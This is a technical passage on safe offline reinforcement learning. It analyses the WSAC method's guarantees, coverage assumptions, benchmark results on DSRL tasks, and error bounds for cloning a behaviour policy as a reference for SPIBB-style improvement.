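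The baseline satisfies every constraint, so a solution always exists, and a standard linear-programming solver finds it one state at a time. The guarantee of Nadjahi and colleagues then holds for each objective separately. Adding objectives reduces accuracy very little, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. But the constraints apply at every state, so the method rules out a policy that adds a little cost at one state and saves much more at another.

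This guarantee needs no budget. Satija and colleagues consider that an advantage because users often do not know the right budget in advance, but they also explain how to add one. The learned policy's cost is at most the baseline's cost plus the estimated change in cost plus an error term ξ. If the baseline's cost is 14, the predicted reduction is 6 and ξ is 1.5, the new policy's cost is at most 9.5, which is within a budget of 10. If ξ is 3 instead, the bound is 11 and the method returns no solution. A baseline that is over budget can therefore still yield a policy that is provably within budget, if the data support a large enough reduction.

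### WSAC: comparison through critics

Counting fails when states rarely recur. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei and colleagues, compares policies through critics instead. Its method, WSAC (weighted safe actor-critic), assumes a reference policy that "can be queried at any state", meaning that its action probabilities are available even at states missing from the dataset.

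WSAC builds on relative pessimism, which Cheng and colleagues developed in 2022 for problems with reward alone. Many critics may fit a dataset about equally well, and absolute pessimism scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. Suppose the behaviour policy is worth 0.8 but one plausible critic values it at 0.5, while a second policy is worth 0.6 and no plausible critic values it below 0.55. Absolute pessimism ranks the second policy higher, although it is worse.

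Relative pessimism scores a policy by its smallest advantage over the behaviour policy across all plausible critics. The behaviour policy scores zero because its advantage over itself is zero under every critic. If a second policy has a true advantage of −0.2 and the true critic is among the plausible ones, that policy scores at most −0.2, so the learner keeps the behaviour policy.

For a policy π and a critic f, WSAC measures this advantage as

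Δ(π, f) = E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where s and a are the state and action in a record and f(s, π) averages f over the actions that π would take. It measures how badly a reward critic fits the data as

B_r(π, f) = max over w of | E[ w(s, a) ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) ) ] |.

The term in the inner brackets is the critic's inconsistency from one step to the next, and each w is a candidate density ratio. Weighting the records by a policy's density ratio gives the average inconsistency over the states and actions that policy visits, so a small B_r means the critic is consistent on average for every policy whose ratio is among the candidates. B_c is the same quantity with cost in place of reward.

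For each policy, WSAC picks two critics that make it look bad, with a weight η on fitting the data:

f_r minimises Δ(π, f) + η B_r(π, f),
f_c maximises λ Δ(π, f) − η B_c(π, f).

It then selects the policy π̂ with the highest score:

score(π) = Δ(π, f_r) − λ max(0, Δ(π, f_c)).

The second term penalises cost above the behaviour policy's and gives no credit for lower cost. The user fixes λ in advance, so unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it has no update rule in this objective.

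### Why the best policy cannot score below zero

Theorem 4.1, the main theorem about this objective, guarantees that π̂ earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy β and has at most 1/λ more cost. It assumes that data from β is unlimited, that the critic class includes the true critics of every candidate policy, and that β is itself a candidate. J_r and J_c are per-step averages (discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ), and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof has six steps.

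1. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives J_r(π) − J_r(β) = Δ(π, Q_r) and J_c(π) − J_c(β) = Δ(π, Q_c), where Q_r and Q_c are the true critics of π.
2. The true reward critic is perfectly consistent, so B_r(π, Q_r) = 0. WSAC could have picked Q_r but picked the minimiser f_r, so Δ(π, f_r) + η B_r(π, f_r) ≤ Δ(π, Q_r). Since B_r is never negative, Δ(π, f_r) ≤ J_r(π) − J_r(β).
3. The same reasoning for cost gives Δ(π, f_c) ≥ J_c(π) − J_c(β).
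4. Therefore score(π) ≤ J_r(π) − J_r(β) − λ max(0, J_c(π) − J_c(β)).
5. Now let π be the behaviour policy. The logged actions come from β, so Δ(β, f) = 0 for every critic f. Both comparison terms vanish and the score is 0. The best policy π̂ must score at least as well, so score(π̂) ≥ 0.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give λ max(0, J_c(π̂) − J_c(β)) ≤ J_r(π̂) − J_r(β). The left side is at least 0, so reward does not fall. The right side is at most 1, so the extra cost is at most 1/λ.

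The published proof handles both critics in one inequality. That inequality can fail when the policy has a lower cost than β and the chosen cost critic fits the data imperfectly. Treating the critics separately, as in steps 2 and 3, avoids this failure and leads to the same conclusion.

With λ = 100, the slack is 0.01 per step. Spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, this adds up to 10 units of cost, half the tightest Safety Gymnasium budget in DSRL. Step 6 also limits the extra cost more tightly, to at most the reward gain divided by λ. A policy that gains 0.2 in reward can therefore add at most 0.002 in cost per step.

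To see how the score works in the one-step example, suppose half the records show action A and half show B, so the behaviour policy has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.05. Suppose also that η is large enough to make the critics accurate for both actions. The data don't constrain the values of the unseen action C, so WSAC can pick a reward critic that gives C a value of 0 and a cost critic that gives it 1.

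| Policy | Reward comparison | Cost comparison | Score with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | +0.2 | +0.05 | −4.8 |
| Always B | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Always C | −0.8 | +0.95 | −95.8 |

WSAC rejects C, which the unprotected learner in the previous section chose. But it also rejects A, although A is within the budget of 0.1 and has the highest reward of the logged actions. The score does not include the budget, so nothing in it favours using the part of the budget that the behaviour policy leaves unused. WSAC would choose A only if λ were below 4.

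The theorem still holds when η = 0, where the critics are not fitted to the data. If the class of critics is rich enough, every departure from the behaviour policy then scores below zero, so WSAC returns the behaviour policy, which satisfies the theorem without any improvement.

### With finite data

The version of the algorithm for real datasets works in rounds. In each round it fits the two critics to the current policy and then updates the policy to favour actions with a high value of

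f_r(s, a) − λ max(0, f_c(s, a) − f_c(s, π_ref)).

The last term averages the cost critic over the reference policy's actions at state s, so this step needs that policy's action probabilities. The final output is one of the policies from all the rounds, chosen at random.

The guarantee for this version covers any reference policy whose density ratio is among the candidates w. The learned policy's reward falls below the reference policy's, and its cost rises above the reference policy's, by at most an error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is now the number of records, plus terms for imperfect critics and imperfect policy updates. The cost bound also has a slack of V_max/λ, where V_max = 1/(1 − γ). This slack is much larger than the 1/λ in Theorem 4.1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, it equals 1, the largest possible cost per step, so every policy satisfies the bound. A slack of 0.01 requires λ = 10,000.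 Such a large weight also widens the range of the function that the policy updates optimise, so they need more rounds to become accurate.

### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

WSAC's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover the policy WSAC is compared against. The behaviour policy meets this condition automatically. All-policy coverage requires bounded density ratios for every policy the learner might consider. Wei and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for safety problems, because the dataset would have to include nearly every dangerous action in every dangerous state.

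They also use a more lenient measure of coverage than the largest density ratio, namely the root mean square of the ratio over the data. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state-action pair that makes up 0.01% of the records and otherwise matches the data. Its largest ratio is 100, but the root mean square is only about 1.4. A few badly covered pairs therefore do limited damage, as long as the policy rarely visits them. Even under this weaker condition, the critic class must contain a good approximation for every candidate policy.

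Earlier guarantees for offline learning with costs and general critics assumed all-policy coverage. One such guarantee appears in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Hong, Li and Tewari. The paper's primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier.

Wei and colleagues expect all primal-dual methods to share this requirement. To adjust the multiplier, such a method has to estimate the cost of each intermediate policy. If the data do not cover one of these policies, the estimate may be wrong and the multiplier may move in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Cui and Du that coverage of a single pair of strategies is not enough for offline learning in two-player games. A primal-dual method resembles such a game, with the policy and the multiplier as opponents.

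This is a conjecture, and the comparison with games is loose because the multiplier never acts in the environment. It only changes the weight on cost, which has an exactly known effect on the objective. Hong, Li and Tewari treat the question as open in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They need all-policy coverage only to make the cost and reward estimates accurate, and they suggest that pessimistic cost estimates and a different rule for the multiplier might relax this requirement.

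The conjecture was already false as a claim about primal-dual methods in general. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions that requires the data to cover only an optimal policy. Their method searches over occupancies and caps the density ratio at every state-action pair throughout training, so it never has to evaluate a policy that the data doesn't cover. It also tightens the constraint slightly so that the final policy meets the original constraint with high probability. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a known margin. The number of records the method needs grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, and Chen and colleagues show that no method can avoid this.

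That result left open whether the conjecture holds for large problems with general critics. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, claim that it does not. Their primal-dual method, PDOCRL, optimises density ratios and the policy together, and needs coverage only of an optimal policy. Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. They also assume a known bound on the optimal policy's density ratio and a class of critics that can represent the relevant values of every candidate policy. Their comparison of methods includes another primal-dual algorithm with partial coverage, from a 2024 paper. Three of that paper's four authors also wrote the WSAC paper.

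The conjecture seems to hold only in a narrower form, which is that evaluating each intermediate policy with critics requires broad coverage. Ko and colleagues give this obstacle as their reason for choosing a different formulation. The two kinds of guarantee also differ. PDOCRL's final policy is guaranteed to be close to the best one within the budget, up to an error that shrinks with more data, while WSAC's is guaranteed to be close to or better than a chosen reference, whether or not that reference is within the budget.

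### Only as safe as the reference

This last difference limits the safety guarantees that WSAC's theorems provide. On DSRL's CarCircle task, a plain clone of the data has an average cost of 3.74 times the budget. If the behaviour policy has about the same cost, a learned policy with that cost would satisfy Theorem 4.1. WSAC might do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem therefore allows unsafe behaviour when the reference policy is unsafe, which is a practical problem when the only available data come from unsafe policies.

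The version of the theorem for finite data seems to offer a remedy, because the user can choose a safer reference if the data cover it. The practical algorithm does not make use of this freedom. Its inputs are the dataset, the networks and the weights, with no reference policy among them. For each small batch of records, it updates the policy to minimise

−Δ(π, f_r) + λ max(0, Δ(π, f_c)),

and Δ compares the policy's actions with the logged ones. Each logged action is a sample from the behaviour policy, so averaging over records gives the right comparison without anyone knowing the behaviour policy's probabilities. This spares WSAC the errors of a clone. But the comparison is correct only if the reference is the behaviour policy. To measure a policy against a safer one, the algorithm would need that policy's actions at the logged states.

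The practical objective is also more permissive in one respect, because it averages over the batch before applying the max. Lower costs at some states can then offset higher costs at others. The theoretical update applies the max to each state-action pair, so it penalises every action that looks more costly than the reference.

### Results on four tasks

Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on four DSRL tasks, with the benchmark's usual budgets, training runs and test episodes. The table gives normalised reward / normalised cost. Besides the clones, it includes two of the baselines that the paper took from the 2023 benchmark results: the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues and Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) of Xu and colleagues.

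| Task | WSAC | CDT | CPQ | Clone | Safe clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 1.07 | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 4.71 | 0.52 / 0.65 |
| CarCircle | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.58 / 3.74 | 0.50 / 0.84 |
| PointButton | 0.11 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 1.57 | 0.58 / 4.30 | 0.27 / 2.02 | 0.16 / 1.10 |
| PointPush | 0.07 / 0.61 | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0.11 / 0.80 |
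| Average | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 1.06 | 0.51 / 1.61 | 0.44 / 2.85 | 0.32 / 0.85 |

WSAC is the only method with an average cost within budget on all four tasks, and its cost is well below the clone's on each. Its reward matches the clone's on BallCircle and exceeds it on CarCircle, but is less than half the clone's on PointButton and PointPush. In a separate test with a single budget of 40, it again earned less reward than the clone on those two tasks. The theorem guarantees reward at least as high as the behaviour policy's, so if the clone is a fair stand-in for that policy, the guarantee did not hold on half the tasks. The paper's claim that WSAC is comparable or superior to the best baseline in every case is too strong. On CarCircle, both CDT and CPQ earned more reward within budget, and on PointPush, CDT earned three times as much at nearly the same cost.

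The theorem explains little of this pattern, because the implementation departs from its assumptions in several ways. The weight λ stays between 1 and 20, so even the idealised slack of 1/λ is at least 0.05 per step, or 50 units over 1,000 steps. The implementation also adds a fixed overestimate of about 30 to the cost critic when it updates the policy, which probably makes the policy more cautious and may account for some of the lost reward. Finally, it squares a critic's inconsistency, whereas the theory uses a weighted average to avoid the bias that squaring introduces.

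Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1. They repeated each test ten times.

| Version | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Without the special policy-update rule | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Without the penalty on extra cost over the reference | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Without the Bellman regulariser (the η terms) | 0.323 | 0.684 |

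Removing the Bellman regulariser, which keeps the critics consistent with the data, raised cost to more than three times the limit and lowered reward. Theorem 4.1 allows this removal (η = 0), so the result shows how much the theorem relies on unlimited data and exact optimisation. Removing the penalty on extra cost, which is the paper's main departure from primal-dual methods, made no measurable difference. In this test, safety depended far more on fitting the critics to the data than on the form of the comparison with the reference.

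The 2025 results for PDOCRL can be roughly compared with WSAC's on two tasks. PDOCRL had a reward of 0.61 and a cost of 0.21 on BallCircle, and a reward of 0.63 and a cost of 0.11 on CarCircle. Its costs were lower than WSAC's, and its rewards were slightly lower. The two teams used the same datasets but tuned and trained their methods separately, which could easily explain the small differences in reward.

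### Where a reference policy already exists

Wei and colleagues name network scheduling and control as fields that already have good enough reference policies. A rule for assigning network traffic, for example, gives an action for any situation, including ones missing from the records. Laroche and colleagues give two other cases, a policy trained in a simulator before its use in the real environment and a dialogue system that experts designed by hand and now want to optimise. In these settings, the owner can run the reference on new inputs and see its actions, so the assumption behind SPIBB and WSAC is reasonable. Records of human drivers or doctors don't come with such a program, and for these Wei and colleagues suggest cloning the behaviour policy from the data.

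## Recovering the behaviour policy by cloning

The appendix of *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a cloning estimator for problems with finitely many states and actions:

β̂(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s)  if state s appears in the dataset,
β̂(a | s) = 1 / |A|  if it does not.

The first line is the count formula from the first section, where n(s, a) is the number of records with state s and action a, and n(s) is the number with state s. At states without records, the clone β̂ chooses uniformly at random among the |A| actions. According to the appendix, the gap between the clone and the behaviour policy is of order min(1, |S|/N), where |S| is the number of states and N is the size of the dataset, so a large dataset gives a very accurate estimate. That rate holds for one narrow definition of the gap. The estimate improves much more slowly under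 the definition needed for methods that use the reference's action probabilities.

### From counts to neural networks

The count formula is a maximum-likelihood estimate. At each state, the clone maximises Σ n(s, a) log π(a | s) subject to its probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, the ratio n(s, a) / π(a | s) is the same for every action, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts. A neural network trained with the cloning loss from the first section solves the same problem, except that its parameters link the probabilities at different states.

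At a state without records the sum is empty, so every choice of probabilities fits the data equally well. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that maximum likelihood has no rule for breaking such ties. The uniform fallback is one such rule. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) use it too in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* and consider it no worse in general than the alternatives. That is reasonable when nothing is known about the actions, but in a driving problem, slowing down is usually safer than a random action. A network has no explicit fallback and extrapolates from the states it was trained on, which may work well at a similar state and badly at a very different one.

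### What the error bound covers

The figure min(1, |S|/N) comes from a lemma by Rajaraman and colleagues about deterministic policies, which always take the same action at a given state and time step. The data consist of N independent trajectories of H steps each. "Error" here means the probability that the clone takes a different action from the original policy, averaged over the states that the original policy visits. One visit is enough to copy a deterministic action exactly, so the clone can err only at states and time steps missing from the data. If the policy reaches a state with probability p at a given step, all N trajectories miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected error. This bound never exceeds 4/(9N), and its sum over all states is of order |S|/N.

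The argument fails for a stochastic policy, because one visit to a state does not show how likely each action is there. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the distance between the estimated and true action probabilities shrinks no faster than about √(|A|/N), even with a single state. If a driver brakes in 5% of visits to a state, the standard error of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points after 100 visits and 0.7 points after 1,000.

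Their bound for stochastic policies therefore concerns expected return. Averaged over possible datasets, the clone's return is below the behaviour policy's by at most order |S|H² log N / N. Return can converge faster than the probabilities because the counts are unbiased. Some datasets produce clones that brake too rarely and others produce clones that brake too often, so the errors largely cancel in the average. The same bound covers cost, since cloning ignores the rewards and r can be replaced with 1 − c. But a user has only one dataset. With a single state and a single step, the cost of the resulting clone typically differs from the behaviour policy's by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√N.

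| Result | What it limits | Policies covered | N counts | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | chance of a different action | deterministic | trajectories | \|S\|/N |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | expected loss of return, with rewards up to 1 per step | stochastic too | trajectories | \|S\|H² log N / N |
| Kumar and colleagues | expected loss of return, with a total of at most 1 per trajectory | stochastic too | transitions | \|S\|H/N, up to logarithms |
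| Rajaraman and colleagues | distance between action probabilities | stochastic | trajectories | at least √(\|A\|/N) |

The theorem by Kumar and colleagues has another term, which measures how far the behaviour policy is from the best policy. The table omits this term because it does not affect how well the clone recovers the behaviour policy.

The paper also uses N inconsistently. It defines N as the number of individual transitions but takes its cloning bound from the theorem by Rajaraman and colleagues, where N counts trajectories. Wei and colleagues likewise count independent transitions. The argument about missed states works with independent transitions if the policy is deterministic and stays the same at every step. But logged transitions come in sequences, and each depends on the one before. With 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps each, counting transitions instead of trajectories makes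 the error look 200 times smaller.

Converting the clone's action error into a bound on lost return introduces the horizon H. Suppose there are |S| = 1,000 states, H = 100 steps per episode and N = 1,000,000 trajectories. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the clone takes a different action from the behaviour policy in about 0.1% of steps. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the bound on lost return is |S|H²/N = 10, out of a possible 100. If the total return is at most 1, as in a task that simply succeeds or fails, the bound is |S|H/N = 0.1. Both bounds allow a loss of a tenth of the maximum return. For costs, the first case is like a cost for every second spent speeding, and the second is like a single cost for a collision that ends the episode.

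### Assumptions behind the estimate

These results assume that the data come from one policy. The estimator in the WSAC paper also assumes that this policy is stationary, meaning it does not change over time. If a driver reacts more slowly towards the end of a long trip, the clone will learn the average reaction time and so react too slowly at the start and too quickly at the end. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this in their theory by learning separate probabilities for each time step, which leaves much less data for each. Datasets from several drivers or from agents still in training raise further problems, which the next section covers.

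The records must also include everything the policy responded to. A driver may brake after seeing brake lights two cars ahead. If the data omit those lights, the clone will brake about as often as the driver did, but at the wrong moments.

Independence matters because a thousand records from a single drive contain much less information than a thousand records from different drives. Records from the same drive share the same road, weather and traffic, and a chance event early in the drive affects everything after it. Selecting trajectories by their outcomes, as in the thinning of the DSRL datasets, also breaks independence.

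The model has to be able to represent the behaviour policy. Suppose a driver brakes hard whenever the gap to the next car is under 10 metres and not at all otherwise. A model that can only vary smoothly with distance will brake lightly at 13 metres and too weakly at 8. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because even the best fit this model can produce is wrong.

Finally, the data must include the states where the method will query the reference. A clone can supply the probabilities that WSAC's theory requires at every state, but at states missing from the data, those probabilities come from the fallback rule or the network's extrapolation.

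### Rare actions and missing states

Thin data cause two problems, and either can make a reference policy dangerous. The first is that the clone can lose rare actions at states that are in the data. Suppose the driver from the earlier example brakes in 5% of visits to a certain state, and the dataset contains ten visits. The probability that none of them shows braking is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so in 60% of datasets the clone never brakes there. In another 32%, exactly one visit shows braking, and the clone brakes 10% of the time, twice as often as the driver. The clone's braking rate averages exactly 5% over all datasets, so a bound on average return can look good even though most clones never brake there. The dataset needs 59 visits to bring the chance of missing the action below 5%.

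The effect of a missing action on safety depends on the action. Omitting swerves into the next lane makes the clone more cautious, but omitting emergency braking removes the driver's main protection against a crash. A penalty that forbids actions outside the reference's support will then also forbid emergency braking, and improving the cost critic cannot restore it while the penalty applies.

The other problem arises at states that the data lack entirely. Suppose that an agent spends 8% of its time in such states and has four actions there, one of which is dangerous and costs 1. The driver would choose it 1% of the time, while the uniform fallback chooses it 25% of the time. The expected cost per step rises by

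0.08 × (0.25 − 0.01) ≈ 0.019.

Over 1,000 steps, that is about 19 units of cost, nearly all of the 20 allowed by the tightest Safety Gymnasium budget in DSRL. The driver would have incurred 0.8 in those states. The calculation assumes that the share of time in unseen states stays at 8%, but random actions may well raise it.

When states are discrete, the dataset gives a rough estimate of this share. Removing a record makes its state disappear from the dataset exactly when that state occurred only once. If the records are independent, the share of records whose state occurs only once therefore estimates how often a new record from the same policy would have a state that is not in the dataset. It does not estimate this for a different policy.

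### Guarantees with an estimated baseline

SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline wherever records are few, depends heavily on the probabilities of rare actions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, examine what happens when a clone replaces the true baseline. They use the count estimator with the uniform fallback, and their theorem applies to any algorithm with a guarantee of the SPIBB type. Suppose the algorithm returns a policy at most ζ worse than a known baseline with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the clone instead, it returns a policy π for which

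J_r(π) ≥ J_r(β) − ζ − (2r_max / (1 − γ)) √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here r_max is the largest absolute reward in a single step, N is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is the extra risk that the user accepts for having to estimate the baseline.

The proof splits the difference between the new policy and the true baseline into two parts:

J_r(π) − J_r(β) = [ J_r(π) − J_r(β̂) ] + [ J_r(β̂) − J_r(β) ].

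The algorithm's guarantee limits the loss in the first bracket to ζ. The second bracket depends on how far the clone's occupancy is from the behaviour policy's. Simão and colleagues compare both occupancies with the one observed in the data. For the behaviour policy, they use a standard concentration inequality, which limits how far an average over independent trajectories can stray from its expected value. For the clone, they argue that the distance must be even smaller because they computed the clone from the same data. This step is plausible, but they do not prove it. They also apply the algorithm's guarantee as though the clone were fixed in advance, reasoning that it could have produced the data.

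A user can reduce ζ by making the algorithm more conservative, but only more data can reduce the second error term. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise one could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had generated it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy. The second term also grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas SPIBB's error grows only with a logarithm of that number.

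For the problem of the previous section, with 25 states, 4 actions and returns of at most 1, the second term falls to 0.1 at about 62,000 trajectories if δ′ = 0.05. SPIBB's bound needed about 33 million records of each well-recorded pair to reach the same value. In theory, then, estimating the baseline adds little to the already very large amount of data required. The faster rate of order 1/N that Rajaraman and colleagues found is consistent with this theorem, because their result averages over datasets, while the theorem has to hold for nearly every dataset.

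Simão and colleagues tested the theory on random problems with 50 states and 4 actions. They used datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories and repeated each setting 250,000 times. On average, the clone performed only slightly worse than the true baseline when data were scarce, but it was much worse in the worst 1% of runs. With few trajectories, SPIBB's worst runs using the clone were about as bad as the clone's own, but with around 100 they were close to SPIBB's results with the true baseline.

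SPIBB's average performance was slightly higher with the clone than with the true baseline. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors sometimes make the clone choose good actions more often, and that SPIBB can exploit these errors while avoiding states where the errors make good actions less likely. Under a cost budget, the algorithm would have to recognise the states to avoid from cost estimates based on the same few records.

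A second experiment used a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities and nine possible thrusts. The helicopter earned up to 10 for finishing near a target corner and lost 1 for exceeding a speed limit. Continuous states can't be counted exactly, so the team tried two clones of the behaviour policy: a neural network, and one based on pseudo-counts, which give less weight to records farther from the current state. The table shows the average return over 1,000 datasets of each size, the first percentile in brackets, and the share of runs that beat the behaviour policy's average. Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi and colleagues, is a version of SPIBB that limits how much the policy can change in each state. Double DQN is a standard algorithm that uses no baseline.

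| Policy | 3,000 transitions | Beats baseline | 10,000 transitions | Beats baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 2.27 (2.18) | | 2.27 (2.18) | |
| Neural clone | 1.47 (0.75) | 0.2% | 1.88 (1.34) | 3.2% |
| Pseudo-count clone | 1.22 (1.05) | 0% | 1.26 (1.14) | 0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 (2.31) | 99.0% | 3.54 (2.82) | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 2.48 (1.71) | 76.0% | 3.30 (2.47) | 99.6% |
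| Soft-SPIBB, pseudo-count clone | 2.66 (1.51) | 78.5% | 3.45 (2.09) | 98.0% |
| Double DQN | −0.77 (−1.00) | 0.1% | 0.25 (−1.00) | 7.6% |

Even a poor clone was far better than no reference. But with 3,000 transitions, replacing the true baseline with the neural clone raised the share of runs that failed to improve from 1% to 24%. With 10,000 transitions, the failure rate was only 0.4%. The pseudo-count clone hardly improved with more data, which suggests that its errors came mostly from averaging over dissimilar states rather than from a lack of data.

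### The matching guarantee for cost

The theorem concerns reward only, but the same approach gives a bound on cost. Satija and colleagues have already extended SPIBB so that each objective has its own guarantee against a known baseline. Write ζ_c for the tolerance on cost, and split the change in cost as before:

J_c(π) − J_c(β) = [ J_c(π) − J_c(β̂) ] + [ J_c(β̂) − J_c(β) ].

The first bracket is at most ζ_c with probability at least 1 − δ. For the second, writing expected cost in terms of occupancy gives

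J_c(β̂) − J_c(β) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ ( d_β̂(s, a) − d_β(s, a) ) c(s, a)
 ≤ (c_max / (1 − γ)) × ½ Σ | d_β̂(s, a) − d_β(s, a) |.

The factor ½ appears because costs lie between 0 and c_max. In the worst case, the clone moves some share of its time from pairs that cost nothing to pairs that cost c_max, and the sum of absolute differences counts this share twice. Simão and colleagues bound that sum by twice the square root in their theorem. The result is

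J_c(π) ≤ J_c(β) + ζ_c + (c_max / (1 − γ)) √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. The bound on occupancies involves neither reward nor cost, so it serves for both, and adding a cost constraint does not use up any more of δ′. The statement does inherit the unproved steps in the original argument.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the earlier problem with 25 states and 4 actions has an expected discounted cost of 6, with γ = 0.95, c_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05. If the budget is 10 and ζ_c is 1.5, the last term, which comes from estimating the baseline, must be at most 2.5 to keep the bound within the budget. This requires about 10,000 trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories the last term is 7.9 and the bound on cost is 15.4, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy meets the budget. In practice the user also has to estimate J_c(β) by averaging the logged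 costs, which adds further sampling error.

Larger problems lack useful counts, but the guarantee still has additive error terms. *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict logged actions, keeps its internal representation of the state, and runs an offline algorithm on it. Its improvement guarantee subtracts the error in the estimated improvement over the clone and the amount ε_β by which the clone's return falls short of the behaviour policy's. A constrained version needs a separate ε for cost, because a clone can match the behaviour policy's return while exceeding its cost, for example by driving slightly faster and braking slightly later.

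### Compounding error

Cloning makes a policy accurate at the states in the data, but the clone's own mistakes can take it elsewhere. A car that drifts half a metre from its usual line reaches a position that a good driver seldom recorded, where the clone's next action is less reliable. Rajaraman and colleagues recount the usual worst-case calculation, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers after its first error, the expected number of steps off course is

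Σ ( 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ )  for t = 1 to H,

which is at most H²ε. With ε = 0.001, the clone spends on average 4.9 steps off course in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in an episode of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the damage. If every error costs a fixed amount and the clone then recovers, the damage only doubles.

For problems with finitely many states, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every method has a worst-case loss of at least order |S|H²/N, even if the learner can act in the environment and query the original policy for its action in each state it reaches. When the environment's transition probabilities are known and the original policy is deterministic, their method MIMIC-MD reduces the loss to at most order |S|H^1.5/N by copying the recorded actions and using the transition probabilities to choose a policy in the remaining states.

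The role of the horizon is also the subject of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Part of the H² comes from allowing a different policy at every time step, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the behaviour policy is deterministic and belongs to a known set of M policies, and the clone is any member of the set that agrees with all N trajectories. Count each trajectory as a single observation. A policy that would disagree with the behaviour policy somewhere in more than a fraction q of trajectories agrees with all N of them with probability at most e^(−qN). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits the data therefore has

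q ≤ log(M/δ) / N.

The clone and the behaviour policy follow the same course until they first disagree, so the expected loss is at most Hq, even if the clone never recovers. If one policy applies at all times, M = |A|^|S| and this bound grows in proportion to H. If the policy can change at every step, M = |A|^(|S|H) and the bound again grows with H². In the earlier example of 1,000 states, 100 steps and a million trajectories, a stationary deterministic policy with four actions has a loss of at most 0.14 with 95% probability, compared with about 10 under the general bound. Few logged policies are deterministic, however. For example, the agents that produced DSRL's robot data varied their actions by design.

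Continuous actions are harder, because the clone practically never reproduces a steering angle or a throttle setting exactly. The question is then whether small deviations die out or grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor g and adds a new error e:

xₜ₊₁ = g xₜ + e.

Suppose a cloned driving policy starts on the intended path, and each step multiplies its deviation from that path by g and adds an error e. With g = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10e. With g = 1.1, it reaches about 1,160e after 50 steps, so an error of one millimetre per step becomes a deviation of more than a metre. The original driver may keep g below 1 by correcting every drift. But if the driver rarely drifted, the data contain few corrections for the clone to learn, and its g may be above 1 even if its average error on the logged actions is low.

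Many offline safe methods never let the clone control the system. A penalty that compares the learned policy with the clone only at logged states is affected by errors in the clone's probabilities but not by the clone's drift. Drift matters when the clone is the final policy or an emergency fallback. It also matters when the learned policy relies on the clone at run time, as BCQ does when it draws candidate actions from its generator. The clone is then used in the states that the learned policy visits, which may differ more from the data than the states the clone would visit on its own.

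### Checking a clone

Researchers usually check a cloned policy by measuring the likelihood it assigns to records held out of training. Simão and colleagues held out 20% of each helicopter dataset and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the held-out data. Holding out whole trajectories is better than holding out individual records, because neighbouring records in a trajectory are nearly identical and a network can score well on held-out records by memorising their neighbours.

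Held-out likelihood is a weak test of how well a clone reproduces rare actions, because it averages over all records. Suppose a driver brakes 5% of the time in states that make up 1% of the data, and the clone brakes there only 1% of the time. The average loss rises by about 0.0004, which is too little to notice. If the clone gives braking zero probability in those states, a single held-out example of it makes the loss infinite, but the holdout may not contain one. With ten training visits to such a state, a 20% holdout contains two or three more, and the chance that any of them shows braking is only about 10 to 14%.

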